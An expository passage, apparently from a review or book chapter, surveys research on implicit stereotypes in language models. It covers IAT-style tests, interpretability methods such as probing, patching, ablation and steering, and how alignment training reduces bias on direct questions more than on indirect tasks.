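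A second experiment tested whether reasoning weakens every kind of association. Some words seem neutral but usually appear alongside positive or negative words. "Cause", for example, often comes before words like "damage", and "restore" before words like "peace". People rate such words as neutral when asked directly but associate them with good or bad things on indirect tests. Without reasoning, the models showed the same associations. Reasoning did not significantly change them in any model family, though the scores of GPT and Claude rose slightly.

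This result limits the parallel with human deliberation. If reasoning simply replaced automatic associations with considered judgements, it should have affected "cause" and "restore" as well, because the models also rated these words as neutral when asked directly. Instead, reasoning helped only with social groups, and only in some models. Apsel and Jones suggest that it brings in values from alignment training, which covers stereotypes about women but presumably not the connotations of "restore". (The non-social experiment used a single set of words, so it could have missed a small reduction, but not one as large as Claude's for gender and career.)

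Devine's account of prejudice has a similar structure, in which people who reject a stereotype use controlled thought to replace it with their own beliefs. But a lower score does not show that a model does this. A model that recognises the test can score zero whatever its associations are, for instance by giving Julia and Ben an equal mix of career and family words. Claude also went well past zero on some topics, scoring −0.247 for gender and power and −0.719 for body weight. Apsel and Jones acknowledge that reasoning models may do better only on this task and still show bias elsewhere.

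### How reliable the scores are

A person who takes the IAT twice often gets quite different scores. In a 2020 review, Greenwald and Lai put the average correlation between the first and second scores at about 0.5. With that correlation and the same spread of scores both times, someone with a D score of 0.8 in a group that averages 0.4 would be expected to score 0.6 the next time, halfway back to the average. One IAT is therefore a poor basis for conclusions about an individual. The averages of large groups are much more stable because chance errors in individual scores largely cancel out.

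Researchers can repeat a test on a model as often as they like, so chance variation is less of a problem, but repetition does not remove errors that come from a prompt's wording. The supplementary tables of Bai and colleagues show how much GPT-4's average scores changed between versions of the same test. The pilot ran from December 2023 to January 2024, and the other four versions ran between March and May 2024.

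| Association | Pilot | Original instructions | First rewording | Second rewording | Synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Black" and negative words | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| Disability and negative words | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Men and career | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.17 |
| Men and science | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.37 |
| Men and power | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
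| Hispanic names and negative words | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Arab or Muslim names and negative words | 0.56 | −1.00 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.16 |

The scores for "black" and disability were stable, partly because they were near the maximum and had little room to change. The score for gender and career fell from 0.92 to 0.17 when synonyms replaced the words on the lists. The new lists included rarer words like "nuptials" and "kinfolk", so GPT-4 may associate women strongly with the word "wedding" but less strongly with family in general. But for gender and power, the synonyms gave the highest score.

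The largest changes were for names. GPT-4's score for Hispanic names fell from 0.89 in the pilot to zero a few months later. For Arab or Muslim names it fell from 0.56 to −1, meaning GPT-4 reversed the stereotype completely in all 50 runs. A small rewording of the instructions raised the score to 0.21. OpenAI may have updated GPT-4 between the pilot and the later tests, but that cannot explain the differences among the later versions of the test, which Bai and colleagues ran over the same two months.

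The order of the words could matter too. Bai and colleagues shuffled the list for every run, so their averages cover many orders, but they did not measure the effect of order separately.

These changes also make the usual confidence intervals misleading. For gender and career, the 95% interval was 0.84 to 1.00 with the first rewording and 0.03 to 0.32 with synonyms. Each interval covers only the variation from rerunning the same version, and the two don't overlap. A fair comparison of two models would therefore need several sets of instructions and word lists. Apsel and Jones used only one set of instructions for each condition, so the contrast between Claude and Gemini may look different with another.

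## Where stereotype information sits inside a network, and whether the model uses it

The chatbot tests described so far rely on a model's answers. But some developers publish their models' weights, so researchers can run these models themselves, record the activations at each layer and change them during the run. This lets researchers test the claim about process more directly, by checking whether mentioning a group changes the activations and whether that change alters the answer.

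Showing that a model uses stereotype information takes more than finding it in the activations, because activations can contain information that has no effect on the answer. For example, a tiny model that scores job applicants might have only two activations. The first is 1 if the applicant is over 50 and 0 otherwise. The second is the applicant's years of experience, and the score is twice the second activation. A researcher can read from the activations whether an applicant is over 50, but the model doesn't use that information, since changing the first activation from 1 to 0 doesn't change the score.

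### Reading activations and changing them

Researchers have five main methods for studying what activations contain and what they do.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What a clear result can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | activations from many texts, each with a label such as "man" or "woman" | a classifier, and its accuracy on new texts | the information is readable at that layer |
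| Activation patching | two texts that differ in one respect | the change in the answer when activations from one text replace those from the other | the difference between these activations can change the answer |
| Sparse autoencoder | the activations for a text | a long list of features, few of them active | which features become active with which topics |
| Ablation | a text, and a part or feature to switch off | the change in the answer | the answer depends on that part |
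| Steering | a text, a direction in the activations and a strength | the change in the answer | a push in that direction can control the answer |

The simplest kind of *probe* multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · h + b)))

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Researchers fit w and b to labelled examples and test the probe on new ones. The weights also define a direction in the activations, such as from male to female.

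A probe's high accuracy does not show that the model uses the information. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) demonstrated this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* with small networks trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe could still tell past from present in one of these networks 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% when the training data had mixed tenses. Much of this information came from the ready-made word vectors the networks started with. With random starting vectors, the probe's accuracy on this type of network fell to 61%, still above the 50% expected from guessing.

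To find out what a model uses, researchers have to change something. In *activation patching*, they run the model on two texts, such as one about a sister and one about a brother, copy the activations at one layer from the first run into the second, and let the model finish. Repeating this for every layer and text is slow, so researchers often estimate the effect with *attribution patching*:

estimated effect = gradient · (activations in run 1 − activations in run 2)

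The gradient measures how fast the score for an answer changes as each activation changes. If the score rises by 0.5 for each unit of one activation, and the two runs differ by 3 units there, that activation contributes an estimated 1.5. This assumes the score keeps changing at the same rate, which may not be true when the runs differ a lot.

Single activations are hard to interpret because each one often takes part in many unrelated calculations. A *sparse autoencoder* therefore converts the activations into a longer list of features, most of them zero, and rebuilds the original from those that are active:

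h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each f is the strength of a feature, and each d is its direction. Researchers name a feature after the texts that activate it most strongly. They can *ablate* it by setting its f to zero before rebuilding the activations, or *steer* the model by adding a multiple of d to the activations.

*Amnesic Probing* (2020) combined probes with ablation by removing only the information that a probe can read. With a linear probe, this means subtracting the part of the activations that lies along the probe's direction. In the applicant model, this would set the age number to zero for everyone without changing any score. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) describes two controls. Removing the target information should reduce performance more than removing the same amount of random information, and performance should recover when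 researchers put the target information back. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that patching, unlike removal, tests whether the information is enough to produce a behaviour.

### The best layer for reading and the most influential layer

In *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues used several of these methods on the same stereotypes. They studied Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B in English, Spanish, Dutch and Turkish. The questions covered age, disability, gender identity, physical appearance, socioeconomic status and sexual orientation.

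In one question, a grandson and his grandfather are trying to book a cab by phone, and the model has to decide who was not comfortable using the phone. The answer is not in the text, but Llama chose the grandfather in every language except Turkish. With an added sentence about the grandson struggling with the app, Llama still chose the grandfather in Dutch.

The researchers took the versions with the added evidence, attached either the correct answer or the stereotypical one, and trained probes to tell from the activations which answer was attached. Guessing would score about 0.5. The probes for Llama averaged 0.845 at their best layer, layer 15 of 32, and those for Qwen and Gemma reached about 0.9, also at middle layers. Probes trained on shuffled labels stayed at 0.5, so the result is not just memorisation. But the stereotypical answer was always wrong in these texts, so the probes may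 partly have detected wrongness rather than stereotypes.

By contrast, the influence on the answer, estimated with attribution patching, peaked at the final layer in all three models. The two peaks were 53% of the model's depth apart in Llama, 48% in Gemma and 36% in Qwen.

The layer where a probe works best may be a poor guide to where a change will affect the answer most. The peaks do not show that models store stereotypes in the middle layers and use them only at the end. In Llama, the influence was already detectable at layer 11, before the probe's best layer. A peak at the final layer is also unsurprising, because the model calculates its answer directly from those activations.

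Probing and patching sometimes agree. *It's How You Ask* (2026) compared prompts worded in ways associated with women to the same prompts worded in ways associated with men. Probes worked best at layer 5 of a 28-layer model, and patching also had its largest effects in the first few layers. This agreement may partly be an artifact of patching, since replacing the activations at the start of the network is close to replacing the prompt.

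### Switching off one feature at a time

Tumurchuluun and colleagues also looked for individual features behind the stereotypes. They compared the features active at the stereotypical answer, such as "grandfather", with those active at the alternative, "grandson", and kept the ones that differed most. Of 139 selected Llama features that already had descriptions, 123 matched the category of the question. The disability features, for instance, included groups for autism, psychosis and depression.

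This selection can also pick up features that track a topic rather than a stereotype. For example, a feature that responds only to old age would pass, because "grandfather" and "grandson" name people of different ages. The researchers therefore switched off the features one by one and measured the change in bias on a separate set of stereotypes in English, Spanish and Dutch. They used four ready-made sets of features, two of them for the same Llama model.

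| Feature set | Features tested | Similar effect in all languages | Average change in bias | Tests in which bias fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Scope | 535 | 18% | −0.055 | 62.5% |
| Gemma-Scope | 744 | 6% | −0.016 | 58.1% |
| Qwen-Multi | 702 | 6% | −0.0008 | 50.6% |
| Llama-Multi | 499 | 7% | +0.0002 | 43.4% |

A feature counted as *language-agnostic* if the standard deviation of its effects across languages was less than half their average size. For example, a feature with effects of −0.08, −0.10 and −0.12 in three languages would qualify. Only 6% to 18% of the features passed, and none had similarly stable effects across social categories. Switching off a single feature could also make bias worse. On average, this raised bias about disability by 0.280 in Llama-Scope but lowered it by 0.090 in Gemma-Scope.

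The results depend heavily on the tool. Llama-Scope and Llama-Multi describe the same model, but only Llama-Scope produced a noticeable average effect. It has 50 features active at a time, compared with about 10,800 of 32,768 in Llama-Multi, where each feature probably carries much less of the information. Differences in the sets' training data may also contribute. Even in Llama-Scope, only 9.6% of the tests showed a statistically significant reduction. About 2.5% would do so by chance at the usual threshold, and the other three sets were not far from that, at 1.8% to 4.3%.

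If switching off activations that carry stereotype information barely changes a model's answers, the same information may be reaching those answers by other routes. For a student thesis, *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?*, D'Souza (2026) trained a probe on activations from Llama 3.2 1B to distinguish sentences with a stereotypical ending from sentences with the opposite ending. The probe was right about 80% of the time, but removing about 5% of the activations from its input lowered its accuracy to chance. When D'Souza switched off the most important of these activations in the model itself, the share of pairs in which Llama preferred the stereotypical sentence fell only from 58.2% to 57.7%.

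D'Souza attributes the small change to redundancy. Each layer adds its results to a running total instead of replacing what was there, so information from the original word vectors can bypass a damaged layer. The probe may also have mostly learned which words tend to appear in stereotypical endings, rather than the stereotypes themselves. In GPT-2 Small, the other model in the thesis, a probe did equally well, at 73%, with only the initial word vectors, before any layer had combined the words.

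### Warmth and competence in attention heads

Single features may be too small a unit to capture stereotypes that follow a broad pattern. In *SCoUT*, Wu, Li and Xue (2026) looked for the two dimensions of the stereotype content model in *attention heads*, the parts of each layer that bring in information from other positions in the text. Their main results come from Llama 3.3 70B, which is much larger than the models in most studies of this kind.

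They first needed a warmth and a competence score for each of 98 social groups. Asking for ratings did not work well, because more than a third of the groups received the same warmth rating. Wu and colleagues instead asked the model many times which of two groups was warmer, or more competent, and calculated scores from its choices. Their method assumes that

P(group i beats group j) = Φ( (uᵢ − uⱼ) / √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²) )

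where u is a group's score, σ is how much the judgement of it varies, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If two groups are one point apart and both have a σ of 1, the higher one should win about 76% of the time.

The scores resembled the human pattern. Doctors and teachers came out as both warm and competent, CEOs and lawyers as competent but cold, and housekeepers as warm but less competent. The model also gave each of the four combinations its highest rating on the emotion that the theory predicts.

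Probes could recover these scores from some attention heads, with rank correlations of up to 0.83 for warmth and 0.90 for competence. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers picked the best results from many heads and had only 98 groups. But the probes also gave higher scores to words people had rated as warm or competent than to words with low ratings, which suggests that they had learned more than a list of groups. The separation was clearer for warmth than for competence.

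Wu and colleagues then steered the most sensitive heads while the model wrote reviews of professors. A separate program scored how far each review emphasised communal qualities such as caring for others. The average score was 57.5 without steering, 86.7 with steering towards warmth and 40.4 with steering away from it. Steering away from warmth did not lower the score for Hispanic men, which rose by 7.7 points.

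Steering made the reviews of both men and women warmer, so the heads can influence how warm a text sounds. The experiment does not show that they produce stereotypes, because the unsteered reviews had no clear gender stereotype. Averaged over the four racial groups, men scored 58.8 and women 57.3.

### Why successful steering does not prove use

Steering a feature strongly enough may change an answer through calculations the model would not normally perform. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested this possibility with features that track whether a model has information about a person, film, city or song. Earlier researchers had found that steering one of these features made Gemma 2 2B decline to answer. Che and Li reproduced this result, raising the share of questions the model declined from 33% to 79% for subjects it had no information about.

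They then set the feature to a high value within its natural range. This raised the share by only 1.5 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Setting it beyond that range at the same place raised the share by 12 points. The feature can control the answer, but its ordinary values seem to have little effect on it.

Che and Li propose two further tests, which use pairs of matched questions. *Installation* copies the feature's natural value from a question that the model tends to decline into one that it tends to answer. *Removal* copies the value in the other direction. The result is a share of the natural difference:

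installed share = change after copying the value / natural difference between the questions

Suppose a model declines 10% of questions about familiar films and 40% of questions about unfamiliar ones. If copying the feature's value raises the 10% to 13%, the feature transfers 3 of the 30 percentage points, or 0.1 of the difference. The steered feature actually transferred 0.12, which was not statistically significant. In another model, a set of 147 features that help match verbs to singular and plural nouns transferred 0.95, so the tests can detect a feature that a model relies on.

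Removing information from a model can also give a misleading picture of whether the model uses it. In Llama 3.1 8B, installing the natural value along a direction for unfamiliar things transferred 0.89 of the difference, but removing it eliminated only 0.07. Other parts of the model may carry the same information or compensate for the loss. Failed ablation and successful steering are therefore both weak evidence about whether a model uses particular information.

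This study did not cover stereotypes, but the same tests could be applied to them. Researchers could take two reference letters that differ only in the applicant's gender, copy the natural value along the warmth direction from one to the other, and measure how much of the difference in wording carries over. *SCoUT* steered with fixed strengths chosen by the researchers, so its results can't show how much of that difference comes from the natural values.

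### Impressions of the person typing

A model may also associate traits with the user. Deas and McKeown (2025), in *Artificial Impressions*, studied whether three small open models represent the writer of a prompt as warm or competent. They had each model generate roughly 275,000 sample messages from users with given traits, such as "friendly and meticulous". One message from a caring but unintelligent user began "hey i dont no alot bout computors". Human readers mostly agreed with the intended traits.

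When asked for their impression of "me", the models nearly always gave a flattering answer, so they matched the intended trait only 48% to 57% of the time. Probes on their activations identified the trait correctly about 75% to 90% of the time. Explicit and indirect tests of chatbots diverged in a similar way.

Deas and McKeown then applied the probes to the opening messages of 2,000 real conversations. Messages with higher warmth and competence scores tended to receive answers that a larger model rated as better. Messages with lower competence scores received answers with more hedging words. The probes also scored texts in African American Language, a variety of English that many Black Americans use, lower than matching texts in the English of white Americans, especially on competence.

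These results raise the possibility that dialect affects the quality of help a person gets, but the researchers did not test this by changing the activations. A message that scores low on competence may be vaguer, and that vagueness, rather than any impression of the writer, would then explain a worse or more cautious answer.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) studied how language models represent a user's gender, race and class in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*. They trained probes on messages in which users stated these traits directly, often adding a distraction such as a mention of a rich neighbour, so that the probes would learn to distinguish the user from other people. They then applied the probes to messages that mentioned only a name, a job or a hobby.

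When a user mentioned an occupation, the gender that the probe read from the activations followed the share of women in that occupation in the United States, with a rank correlation of 0.87 for Qwen3 14B, 0.82 for GPT-OSS 20B and 0.79 for Magistral 24B. The training text of OLMo 2 1B is public, so the researchers could also estimate, from a sample of it, the share of women among the people described in each occupation. That share had a correlation of 0.80 with the gender that the probe read from OLMo's activations.

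In a test for effects on advice, GPT-OSS and GPT-5 had to choose between a typically male and a typically female occupation for a user. GPT-5 refused over 98% of requests that began "as a man" or "as a woman". It answered when the system's notes about the user mentioned a sport instead, and with a typically male sport it recommended the typically male job 82.7% of the time. The figure for typically female sports is unclear. The text gives 62.5% for the male job, but the caption of the matching graph describes the percentages as stereotypical recommendations, which would mean 62.5% for the female job. GPT-5 would have recommended the male job about 20 points more often for male sports than for female sports on the first reading, and about 45 points more often on the second.

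Either gap shows that an indirect cue can affect career advice, but not that a representation of gender caused the effect. GPT-5 could, for instance, link boxing directly with physical work without representing the user as a man. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti steered open models along the gender, race and class directions only when asking them to guess the user's first name, parents' country or neighbourhood, not when asking for career advice. They could not examine GPT-5's activations. They describe the links between training text, representations and behaviour as correlations.

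### Removing a stereotype without erasing the group

A model needs information about groups for some tasks, such as recognising that "Amparo" is usually a woman's name. If it uses the same features to classify nurses as women, removing the stereotype would also make it worse at recognising such names. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (Shan and Mueller, 2025) tested whether the two uses can be separated in Gemma 2 9B.

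They adapted the Word Association Test of Bai and colleagues into five tasks. Each prompt listed eight names or occupations, and the model had to label each one. Two tasks measured recognition by having the model assign race or gender labels to 400 names. Two measured stereotypes by having it assign the same labels to 41 occupations. In the fifth, the model chose the education level for each occupation, from high school to a doctorate.

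Recognition has right answers, so Shan and Mueller measured accuracy. For occupations, they measured how far the model's labels were from a reference distribution:

KL = Σ P(c) · log₂[ P(c) / R(c) ]

P(c) is the share of labels in category c, and R(c) is that category's share in the reference. The reference is an even split for gender and race, and American labour statistics for education. If the model always labels nurses as female, the gender divergence is 1. If it does so three times in four, the divergence is about 0.19.

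The researchers selected 100 features per layer in two main ways. They either estimated how much each feature influenced the model's next label or looked for features whose activity correlated with a group. They then switched off the selected features and ran the tasks again. For race and gender, the table shows the effects of switching off features selected on the name tasks.

| Features switched off | Accuracy on names | Bias about occupations |
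|---|---|---|
| Race: none | 94.9% | 0.910 |
| Race: selected by influence | 92.9% | 0.599 |
| Race: selected by correlation | 95.2% | 1.125 |
| Race: selected by both methods | 95.1% | 1.784 |
| Gender: none | 87.3% | 0.686 |
| Gender: selected by influence | 88.0% | 0.644 |
| Gender: selected by correlation | 87.5% | 0.656 |
| Education: none | – | 1.692 |
| Education: selected by influence | – | 2.969 |
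| Education: selected by correlation | – | 1.172 |

Switching off the influential race features reduced racial bias about occupations by 34%, while accuracy on names fell by only about 2%. For gender, bias fell by 6% and accuracy rose slightly. At least some of the stereotyping therefore depends on features the model does not need for recognising names. This is the strongest evidence here for a specific internal cause of biased answers, because the researchers changed the activations and measured the effect on both bias and name recognition.

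The features that correlated with race carried readable information about the group, but they did not push the model towards stereotypical jobs. Switching them off left recognition intact and increased the bias.

For education, removing the more influential features increased bias by 75%, because the model then chose "bachelor" for almost every occupation. Before the ablation, it assigned teachers a bachelor's degree 75% of the time and a master's 25% of the time. Afterwards, it always chose a bachelor's. Its answers for counsellors went from mostly master's degrees to 86% bachelor's and 14% high school. Occupations differ in the education they require, so the ablation seems to have removed useful knowledge along with any stereotype. Removing the correlated features instead reduced bias by 31%.

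The successes for race and gender also have limits. When Shan and Mueller asked for the label before the word instead of after it, every ablation increased racial bias and lowered accuracy on names. The influential features responded to things like dates, technical terms and programming code. Shan and Mueller interpret them as signs of formal language that the model associates with competence. Since the results changed with the format of the answer, some of these features may instead help the model produce a neatly formatted list. The average reduction in racial bias also combines sharp falls for sheriffs and engineers with increases for janitors and carpenters.

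A test with more natural sentences measured how well Gemma identified whom a pronoun referred to. In 240 of the 720 examples, the correct answer went against the usual gender of an occupation. Switching off influential gender features raised accuracy on these examples from 69.6% to 79.6%, with almost no change on the rest. However, the four ways of selecting features gave nearly the same accuracy, between 78.3% and 79.6%. A control that switched off the same number of random features, as in amnesic probing, would show how much the choice of features mattered.

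### In what sense a stereotype is "inside" a model

Researchers can read information about groups from many parts of a network, and some parts affect stereotypical answers in some tasks. The effect of removing one part depends on the category, the language, the answer format and the tool researchers use to divide up the activations. These results fit a looser meaning of "inside" than a thing with a location that researchers could find and remove.

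Even so, the ablations by Shan and Mueller show that changing activations linked to a group can reduce stereotyping while leaving recognition of the group mostly intact, which tests of answers alone could not show. This supports part of the claim about process, but it does not show that the mechanism resembles a human one. No study here traced a single stereotype from the mention of a group, through unaltered activations, to a biased answer.

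Most of the evidence also comes from small open models. Apart from the 70-billion-weight Llama in *SCoUT*, the models examined internally have at most about 24 billion weights, and many have fewer than 10 billion. Size can change the results even within one family. Switching off influential features reduced racial bias by up to 34% and gender bias by 6% in Gemma 2 9B, but reduced racial bias by at most 4% and gender bias by 24% in Gemma 2 2B. Shan and Mueller warn that the smaller model was poor at recognising race from names, which makes its results harder to interpret. Because the pattern reversed between these two models, neither result is a safe guide to the much larger systems that most people use.

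## What happens when stereotypes are suppressed in models and in people

People who have learned that prejudice is wrong often still show biased associations on an IAT. Chatbots that have been through alignment training similarly show less bias on direct tests than on indirect ones. This similarity alone doesn't show that people and models have both learned what not to say while keeping the underlying associations.

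When people or models show less bias in direct answers than in indirect ones, writers often call it "suppression." In Devine's account of people, the word means inhibiting a stereotype and replacing it with a considered belief. A gap between direct and indirect answers does not show that this process is at work. Researchers also need to know what training changed, which they can study in models by comparing the same system before and after training.

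### Removing gender from word vectors

The difference between hiding a bias and removing it first became clear with word vectors. Bolukbasi and colleagues, who had drawn attention to stereotyped analogies, also proposed a repair. They measured a word's gender bias by its position along the direction from "she" to "he":

bias(w) = w · (he − she)

One debiasing method changed word vectors to remove the gender component from every word that is not gendered by definition. It left "mother" unchanged but placed "nurse" at an equal distance from "he" and "she".

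*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) examined the 500 words that had leaned most towards men before the repair and the 500 that had leaned most towards women. A program sorted their repaired vectors into two clusters without any information about gender. The clusters matched the words' original lean 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before the repair. The match was 85.6% for another method, which retrained GloVe to collect gender in a single number that users could drop.

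They also trained a classifier on 1,000 words and tested it on 4,000 others. It identified the test words' original lean 88.9% of the time with Bolukbasi's repair and 96.5% of the time with the retrained vectors, compared with 50% for random guessing.

To see why the groups remain, suppose each word has two numbers, one for gender and one for how often it appears in texts about care and office work.

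| Word | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | (−2, 3) | (0, 3) |
| receptionist | (−1, 3) | (0, 3) |
| captain | (2, −3) | (0, −3) |

The repair sets the gender number to zero, but "nurse" is still close to "receptionist" and far from "captain". In the real vectors, each word also kept most of its old neighbours.

Some of the associations Gonen and Goldberg recovered were not stereotypes. Their most female words included "bra" and "breastfeeding", which any useful set of vectors should place near each other. But they also found that the more an occupation had originally leaned male, the more male-leaning words it had among its neighbours, with a correlation of 0.75 before Bolukbasi's repair and 0.61 after it.

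Gonen and Goldberg warn that a résumé-screening program could use these remaining patterns to favour men without any explicit information about gender, though their result doesn't establish whether any particular program does. The result does show that a bias measure can fall to zero because the repair targeted that measure.

### Llama 3 before and after alignment training

Alignment training may have a similar result if it mainly targets recognisable questions about bias, even though it doesn't target a single direction in this way. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared the base model of Llama 3 70B with a version that had the same pretraining followed by alignment training.

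Researchers wrote 9,232 prompts about stereotypes that link Black people with negative traits, guilt and weapons. An indirect prompt gave the model two words, such as "walkman" and "grenade", and told it to assign "black" to one and "white" to the other. A direct prompt used similar wording but asked the model whether it agreed that one colour word was more related to the weapon and the other to the harmless object. They matched the two kinds of prompt for length and word order.

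| Test | Base model | Aligned model | Score with no bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct questions | 49.6% | 8.1% | 0% |
| Indirect task | 64.1% | 91.4% | 50% |

Alignment training nearly eliminated the model's agreement with stereotypes, but on an indirect task the aligned model followed them more often than the unaligned model did. This goes further than the usual claim that alignment leaves associations unchanged.

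The size of the increase is hard to interpret, though. A base model has not learned to follow instructions, and its score of 49.6% on the direct questions is about what random agree-or-disagree answers would give. Some of the increase on the indirect task may therefore come from the aligned model being better at the task. Sun and colleagues also had the models give their most likely answer every time, so 91.4% measures how consistently the model leaned one way, not how strongly.

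In one variation of the test, the researchers replaced "black" and "white" with names such as DeShawn and Jake. The aligned model then followed the stereotype only 38.5% of the time, so it more often gave the negative word to the white name. In another variation, they told the model to consider black and white "purely as colors". The figure was then 93.6%, almost the same as with no explanation, so the model treated the unexplained words much as it treated colours.

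### Race or colour?

Sun and colleagues looked for the same difference in the activations, this time in the smaller Llama 3 8B. They used activation patching with a question that asks what a placeholder word refers to and offers two answers, "race" or "color". They saved the activations at "black" and "white" from the indirect prompts, inserted them at the placeholder, and measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed. Averaging over the layers the activations came from gives what they call a race-blind score:

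score = change in P(color) − change in P(race)

Suppose both answers start at a probability of 0.4. If the inserted activations raise "color" to 0.5 and lower "race" to 0.3, the score is 0.1 − (−0.1), or 0.2. A positive score means the activations shift the model towards "color" relative to "race", and a negative score means the opposite.

| Words in the original prompt | Base, indirect | Base, direct | Aligned, indirect | Aligned, direct |
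|---|---|---|---|---|
| "black" and "white" | −0.022 | −0.051 | 0.188 | 0.005 |
| Names | −0.038 | −0.042 | −0.345 | −0.334 |
| "black" and "white" as colours | −0.022 | −0.030 | 0.189 | 0.096 |

In the aligned model, activations from the indirect task scored almost the same as those from prompts explicitly about colours. Names moved the answer strongly towards race, so the aligned model could represent race when the wording made it clear.

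Sun and colleagues interpret the base model's near-zero scores as a sign that it represented both meanings. But the base model scored about the same for DeShawn and Jake as for words explicitly labelled as colours, so the test may not work well on the base model, perhaps because the model is poor at answering the question about the placeholder. The evidence that the aligned model treated "black" as a colour is therefore much stronger than the evidence that alignment training caused this.

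Sun and colleagues found some support for a change after alignment using another method. They had the models describe in words their own activations at "black" and "white", then sorted the descriptions. The aligned model produced 74.4% fewer descriptions related to race than the base model on the indirect prompts and 60% fewer on the direct prompts, so the drop was not limited to ambiguous questions.

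### Putting race back in

Sun and colleagues propose that alignment training creates safeguards that work only when a model represents race. If so, making the model represent race should reduce the bias. To test this, they took the activations at "black" and "white" from the text "Race: black and white" and substituted them for the original activations in the indirect prompts. In the aligned 8B model, stereotypical answers fell from 97.3% to 71.2%.

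| Association with "black" | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 90.0% | 57.5% |
| Negative words | 100% | 75.0% |
| Guilt | 100% | 82.5% |

Each of these results comes from only 40 prompts. The replacement worked best in the early layers, especially layers 5 to 14 of 32, and had little or no effect after layer 18. This is causal evidence that early-layer activations at these two words affect the answer. The result also shows that information about a group can reduce stereotyping, whereas Shan and Mueller reduced it by switching features off.

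Further training had a larger effect. After the researchers trained the model on 431 examples in which ambiguous sentences about black and white received answers about race, stereotypical answers fell to 42.4%. Training only the first 20 layers worked equally well, and also reduced agreement with stereotypes on the direct questions from 61.1% to 11.5% and biased answers on a separate question-answering test from 46.5% to 26.4%. When the training included the later layers, the model failed to give a clear answer about 17% of the time, compared with 0.7% before.

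These examples conveyed more than a word's meaning. One training answer described Black and white leaders facing different expectations because of bias in society, so the model may have learned to discuss discrimination whenever the words came up. That would lower its scores even if it had no existing safeguard.

Before the extra training, the aligned 8B model agreed with most of the stereotypes (61.1%) when asked directly. This is a problem for the broader argument, which is about models that reject biased statements but keep biased associations. The 70B model showed that gap, but Sun and colleagues patched and replaced activations in the 8B model. They attribute the difference between the models to larger models being easier to align, but the mechanism they found in the 8B model may not explain the gap in the 70B model.

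### A simpler explanation

The indirect task may mostly have measured associations with colour words. English has many expressions like "blacklist" and "black market", and a model could learn from them to pair "black" with guilt without any reference to people. This would explain why the instruction to think of colours made almost no difference and why using names removed the stereotypical pattern. It would also fit the results of Bai and colleagues, whose highest scores for race all came from colour words.

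This explanation also fits the result of replacing activations. If the negative associations belong mainly to the colour, shifting the word's meaning towards race would weaken them without any safeguard. Making the same replacement in the base model, which has had no alignment training, could separate the explanations. If the negative associations fell by a similar amount there, that would count against a safeguard.

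Colour words cannot explain the results with names. An unbiased model should have scored about 50% on these, but the aligned model scored 38.5%. It leaned against the stereotype, as one would expect if alignment training had made it cautious about linking Black people with guilt or weapons. The safeguard that Sun and colleagues propose may therefore exist, even if the high scores for "black" and "white" are not evidence of a hidden racial stereotype.

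Sun and colleagues count an association as biased if a reader could plausibly take it as racial, whatever the speaker intended. This is a reasonable standard for judging representational harm in a model's output, because a reader who sees "black" next to "guilty" cannot check what the activations represented. But claiming that the model has kept an association with Black people requires evidence that "black" referred to people in the model's internal processing.

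### People who avoid mentioning race

The title *Aligned but Blind* refers to racial colour blindness, the belief that people should not consider or even notice race. Apfelbaum, Norton and Sommers (2012), in *Racial Color Blindness*, review research on what happens when people try to follow this principle.

People typically notice race in less than a seventh of a second, but many avoid mentioning it. In one experiment, white participants saw a set of photographs, half of Black people and half of white people, and had to identify the one a partner was holding by asking as few questions as possible. Asking about race would have eliminated half the photographs. Many participants never asked, although they knew this would hurt their performance, and they avoided the question most when the partner was Black.

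Avoiding mention of race can backfire. Black observers judged white people who did so to be more biased than those who talked about race openly. Apfelbaum and colleagues also cite four studies in which people showed more bias after reading arguments for colour blindness, on both direct and indirect measures. However, Lai, Skinner and colleagues (2016), in *Reducing Implicit Racial Preferences*, report that two of these studies compared those arguments with arguments for multiculturalism, the view that people should appreciate group differences. The difference in those two studies may have arisen because the multicultural arguments reduced bias, not because the colour-blind ones increased it.

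The participants with the photographs had the information about race and withheld it. Sun and colleagues give a nearly opposite explanation for the model not mentioning race, which is that its activations did not represent race clearly enough. They also caution against treating the model as human, since people may have psychological and strategic reasons for ignoring race that are unrelated to confusing it with colour.

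A study of schoolchildren is a closer match to the proposed explanation for Llama, in which a lesson meant to reduce bias makes it harder to recognise when bias matters. The children read a story about a teacher who did or did not promote colour blindness, then read about schoolyard conflicts, some of which involved racial discrimination. Those who had read the colour-blind version were less likely to recognise the discrimination. But the discrimination they read about was obvious, whereas the model had to assign two ambiguous words.

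### Refusing insults and accepting compliments

Alignment training could also suppress stereotypes by teaching a model to refuse certain requests. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Redirected, Not Removed* with seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1. They used seven tasks and nine kinds of social group, from race and gender to caste and accent.

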